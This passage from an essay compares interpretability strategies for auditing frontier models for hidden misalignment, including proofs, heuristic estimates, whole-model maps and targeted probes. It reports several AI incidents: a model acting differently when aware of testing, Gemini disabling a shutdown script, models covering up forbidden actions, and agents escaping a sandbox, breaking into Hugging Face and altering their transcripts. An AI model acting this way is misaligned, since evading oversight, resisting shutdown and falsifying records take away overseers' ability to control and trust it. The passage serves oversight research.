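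The simplest proof runs the model on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, which a computer can check. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. A shorter proof uses the mechanism. If the model attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, the proof only has to show that the other numbers can't interfere enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, so a proof can also test the explanation it uses.

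Their main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern add up. A short proof can't track each one, so it has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. If there are $n$ errors of size $\varepsilon$, the worst total is $n\varepsilon$, while unrelated errors would typically add up to only about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With 10,000 errors of 0.001, the proof has to allow for a total of 10, although the actual total is probably about 0.1. Even for these tiny models, the shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees than checking every input.

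The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, has worked on a less demanding alternative called heuristic arguments. Researchers estimate a quantity by assuming that parts of a calculation are unrelated, then revise the estimate whenever they find a connection. This avoids the worst-case total but gives up certainty, and a hidden objective might consist of the kind of connection that nobody has found.

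Some of ARC's later work addresses rare triggers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two approaches to estimating how often small transformers produce outputs too rare to turn up in a reasonable number of random samples. One searched for inputs that made the output more likely, then corrected for having favoured them. The other fitted a simple distribution to the activations and calculated how often it would produce the output. Both did better than random sampling, and the input search did best. In 2025, ARC said it aimed to use a network's structure to make estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling for the same computing time.

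An estimate is a more realistic aim than a full proof, but it is still far from a safety guarantee for a frontier model. Both also need an exact definition of the output and the range of inputs, and nobody has defined "the model deceives the user" as exactly as "the output is the largest number".

### What an outside reviewer would need to see

For now, a clean map can only be one part of a broader argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and it lists among its limitations that this could be wrong and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument splits the harm expected from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

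$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it occurs}) \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

A clean map would mainly reduce the first factor. In the invented example it falls from 10 to 4.5 per cent, which cuts the product by a little over half if the other two factors stay the same. They may change, because a model that can hide an objective from an audit may also be able to hide it from the monitors meant to limit the harm. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated, arguing that the company has probably not mitigated misalignment it didn't detect. Anthropic's definition of misalignment also allows for cases that nobody can observe, so a search that finds nothing can't rule out misalignment as the company defines it.

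METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment part of this report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers with this sort of access can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but not whether an internal search was thorough or whether the company left out contrary results.

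To give a clean map a definite weight, a reviewer would need at least the following:

- results on planted problems that the people running the search didn't know about, made in several different ways, and on clean models too;
- the audit prompts, with the unexplained share of the activations on each and any signs that the model recognised a test;
- the rule for what counted as a flag, fixed before the search, and every flag that the company investigated and dismissed;
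- the exact version of the model that the map describes, and the tests repeated after any later training.

The reviewer should also be able to run new prompts and interventions, because a company can't anticipate every case an outsider would want to try.

An earlier review shows why the underlying records matter. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. An audit could make the same mistake by counting a prompt that the map couldn't explain as a prompt with nothing wrong. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish the section's conclusion that the risk was very low, and agreed with that conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

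Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. But the public may still not see what the evaluators see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe what was missing. If a similar review covered an internal map, outsiders might learn that METR found the search convincing but be unable to calculate for themselves how much a clean result should reassure them.

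## Should laboratories map whole models or answer particular questions?

Nobody has a complete map of a frontier model, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether laboratories should keep trying to make one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Leo Gao at OpenAI and Nick Cammarata at Goodfire have argued for understanding the whole network.

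### DeepMind's change of direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains how the DeepMind team now chooses its work. Researchers start with a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. They then pick a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should measure progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and use more complicated methods only if these fail.

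Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to zero. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised the rate to about 8 per cent. SAE features did no better at this than a simple steering vector.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team used the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They didn't need to look at its activations because the written reasoning revealed the cause. A model that concealed its reasons would be harder to diagnose.

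The team changed direction partly because of its experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 working on them, measuring progress by reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues now say that nobody knew what a smaller but still nonzero error meant in practice. They learned more from tests on practical tasks, including the one in which SAE features performed worse than simple probes.

In 2025, Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The DeepMind post is milder, saying that ambitious work might succeed with more time and that some of the field should pursue it, though the team disagrees about how much. It also warns that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Someone must also think of a problem before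 there can be a proxy task for it.

### Gao's case for full understanding

That last limitation is central to Gao's argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully, and says these are personal opinions, not necessarily those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

The first argument is that understanding a model helps when its outward behaviour fits more than one explanation. Gao compares this to fixing software. Programmers can make a program print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or they can inspect it with a debugger as it runs, and often discover that several of their assumptions were false. An auditor trying to tell a sincere model from a wary one similarly needs to look inside the model, although a debugger works on code that people wrote and can already read.

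The second reason is that future systems will probably differ from current ones. Developers can't predict when a safety method will stop working unless they know why it works. That knowledge gives them a better chance of noticing that a new model breaks one of the method's assumptions. This is the best argument for a map as protection against failures that nobody has a test for, because a correct explanation has implications beyond the situations that test writers imagined. As a small example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict that long lists would cause mistakes. Nobody has yet used a full explanation to predict a serious failure in a frontier model.

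Gao thinks progress has been quick. The 2022 circuit for Mary and John needed 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a somewhat stricter ablation test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. The next goal is a readable model as capable as GPT-1, which could help researchers make a readable GPT-2.

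Both of those models are far behind the ones overseers worry about. Gao also says that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding devised so far. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows how much work remains.

### Could anyone hold a full explanation?

One commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that one person could answer any question about a model, the commenter thinks it is impossible, because models contain too much detail for one mind.

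Suppose the person could instead look up the relevant details for each question. To be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowledge of the whole model. In a third version, answers need not be certain, only much more reliable than those from simpler methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this version, but now thinks backup units and units that work against the rest of a circuit make it hard in practice. It also sounds to the commenter like DeepMind's programme under another name.

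A map can still be useful if the objection rules out one kind of full understanding. People have good reasons to trust an airliner even though no single engineer understands every part of it. This works because designers limit how the parts affect one another, so a specialist can check one part without knowing all the others. The units of a language model share one crowded residual stream, so people could divide a map among themselves only if both its labels and its connections were reliable.

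Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the data but none that covers all of it. Attribution graphs are already somewhat like these local explanations, and an auditor who relied on them would have to notice when none applied to a new prompt.

### When only the score counts

Interpretability methods usually require more resources than black-box ones. If a laboratory keeps only the methods that beat a black-box baseline on a current task, it will drop research that reveals something about how a model works but doesn't yet improve a score. Over time it could build many useful detectors while still understanding very little about its models.

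Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used in its incident investigations, can improve an auditor's results without explaining the mechanism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In an automated auditing test, agents with this tool found planted misalignment more often than agents using the baseline methods, and could succeed without access to the training data. But a researcher can't trace each claim in the text to a particular part of the activation.

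DeepMind's rules are broader than this criticism suggests. Nanda and colleagues accept understanding as a goal if researchers test it, for example by using an explanation to make a new prediction or by playing an auditing game. They also allow exploratory projects, though they recommend checking for progress after about two weeks. By their account, Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely, following its curiosity and often using an objective task only as a check at the end.

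One reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but argues that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. Comparing a tool with simple baselines is clearly right when a laboratory is deciding whether to deploy it, but that comparison alone is a poor way to decide whether to fund research that might take ten years. A new method may lose at first to one that people have refined for much longer.

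### Anthropic's aim for 2027 and its new priorities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wanted interpretability to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. This is a lower target than Gao's full understanding, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining it. But the target is hard to check, for the same reason that nobody knows a map's detection rate.

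On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly works on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

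One reason Lindsey gives is that as models become more capable, more of their thinking may not appear in their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring may therefore have to rely more on methods that read activations.

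The second reason is that Anthropic needs to work out what caused incidents such as Mythos 5's break-ins and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, and to explain the causes to the public. This often requires knowing what the model was thinking when it acted, or which parts of its situation influenced it. The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

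Anthropic's reasons are mostly about why it needs answers now, whereas DeepMind also pointed to disappointing results. Anthropic's reasons aren't evidence that a full map is impossible. They also complicate DeepMind's advice to begin with the simplest method. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but if later models write down less of their thinking, researchers will need tools that examine the model's internals for more of their questions.

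### What agents would change

Goodfire hopes AI agents will do most of the mapping. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's neurons and circuits directly and to "run experiments at agentic scale". Goodfire has already used agents to describe neurons, and Tigges and colleagues accompany their paper with a browsable atlas of neurons. Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer of the improved InceptionV1 easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this model the first substantial network they mostly understand, although it only classifies images.

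An invented example shows how agents could make it practical to label a whole model. Suppose a model has 10 million neurons, each with two poles to label. A person spending an hour on each label would need 20 million hours, or about 10,000 years of full-time work. If an agent could produce each label for 10 cents, the whole catalogue would cost $2 million, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

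Connections are another matter. With $n$ labelled units, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Twenty million units form about 200 trillion pairs. Even at a thousandth of a cent per pair, checking them all would cost about $2 billion. Researchers could skip most pairs, but a poor rule for choosing which to skip could miss an important connection. Cheap agents would therefore make a full list of neurons affordable long before a full map of circuits.

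Agents could also partly answer the objection that nobody can hold a full explanation in mind. An overseer who had not learned the whole map could ask an agent to find and test the relevant entries. The overseer would have to trust the agent, or check its work by repeating some of the experiments. If 1 per cent of the 20 million labels were wrong, the map would contain 200,000 wrong entries. Checking a random sample would give an estimate of the error rate, but would probably not show whether the one entry that matters to an audit is correct.

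Cheaper labour also makes it easier to answer particular questions. An agent that can study millions of neurons can also write prompts, train a probe and run steering experiments whenever an auditor has a question. If that takes an hour, the auditor has less reason to keep a labelled entry on hand. The map would then be useful mainly for finding questions that neither the auditor nor the agent had thought of.

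### Which uses each programme serves

The six uses for a map don't all need the same kind of research:

| Use | Answering particular questions | Mapping the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Helps only once someone suspects a problem | Can suggest problems nobody suspected |
| Explaining a known behaviour | Serves this directly | Helps if the cause is somewhere unexpected |
| Comparing versions | Covers the properties someone chose to measure | Can reveal other changes |
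| Monitoring conversations | Serves this directly, usually with probes | Can suggest new signals |
| Giving auditors a shared reference | Provides shared tests, but no common catalogue | Serves this if outsiders can use the map |
| Supporting a claim of safety | Gives evidence about named risks | Needed to argue that no dangerous component exists |

Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence for the third use. They studied fine-tuned open models with planted faults, such as hidden triggers, and compared every neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and their methods could find them from the weights. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Both results came from examining many neurons, but neither required a finished map of the model's circuits.

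The results so far favour answering particular questions when an audit of a frontier model has a deadline. Mapmakers could change that by finding a serious fault in a frontier model before anyone had seen the behaviour or written a test for it. Their case would also be stronger if their explanations kept predicting behaviour after further training, or if larger models began to score above zero on the strict measures that Gao describes. The case for DeepMind's approach would be stronger if researchers could keep dealing with new problems within a few weeks using simple tools, as they did with test awareness, and weaker if those tools worked on planted faults but repeatedly missed natural ones.

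A direct comparison would be better still. One group could finish a map of a model before a second group secretly planted faults in some copies of the model and left others clean. Two teams of auditors would get equal budgets, but only one would get the map, and the cost of making it would come out of that team's budget. The map's advantage, if any, should be clearest on faults that neither team had thought to look for.

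### A map that only the developer can draw

To map a model, researchers need its weights or at least its activations. Outsiders have both for open models, and Anthropic researchers have released trained versions of their natural language autoencoders for several of these. testingthewaters notes that the public can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on laboratories' own models, whose architectures are secret, though some of the work probably carries over. Goodfire has also discussed being acquired by OpenAI, according to The Information. If that happened, outsiders would lose a mapmaker that doesn't belong to a frontier laboratory.

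A developer could give outsiders different levels of access to a map of its model. If it published only the labels, outsiders could use them to choose what to test through the ordinary chat interface, but they couldn't check whether the labels were right. If it also let them see which entries were active on their own prompts, they could check the labels and investigate particular answers. To establish that an entry causes a behaviour, they would also need to ablate or steer it. The developer might resist sharing the map because it could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to disable safeguards.

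An incident at OpenAI shows how little access investigators can have. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test there escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the outside investigation, in which METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small, successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't rule out that it had missed better alterations.

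The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry adds that the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. Even a complete map of that model wouldn't have shown the investigators what was active during the break-in unless OpenAI had saved the activations or let them rerun the model on the transcripts. Probes and steering have the same requirement. Outsiders can repeat black-box tests on a released model without the developer's help, but they can check work that depends on internals, whether a full map or a single probe, only as far as the developer allows.
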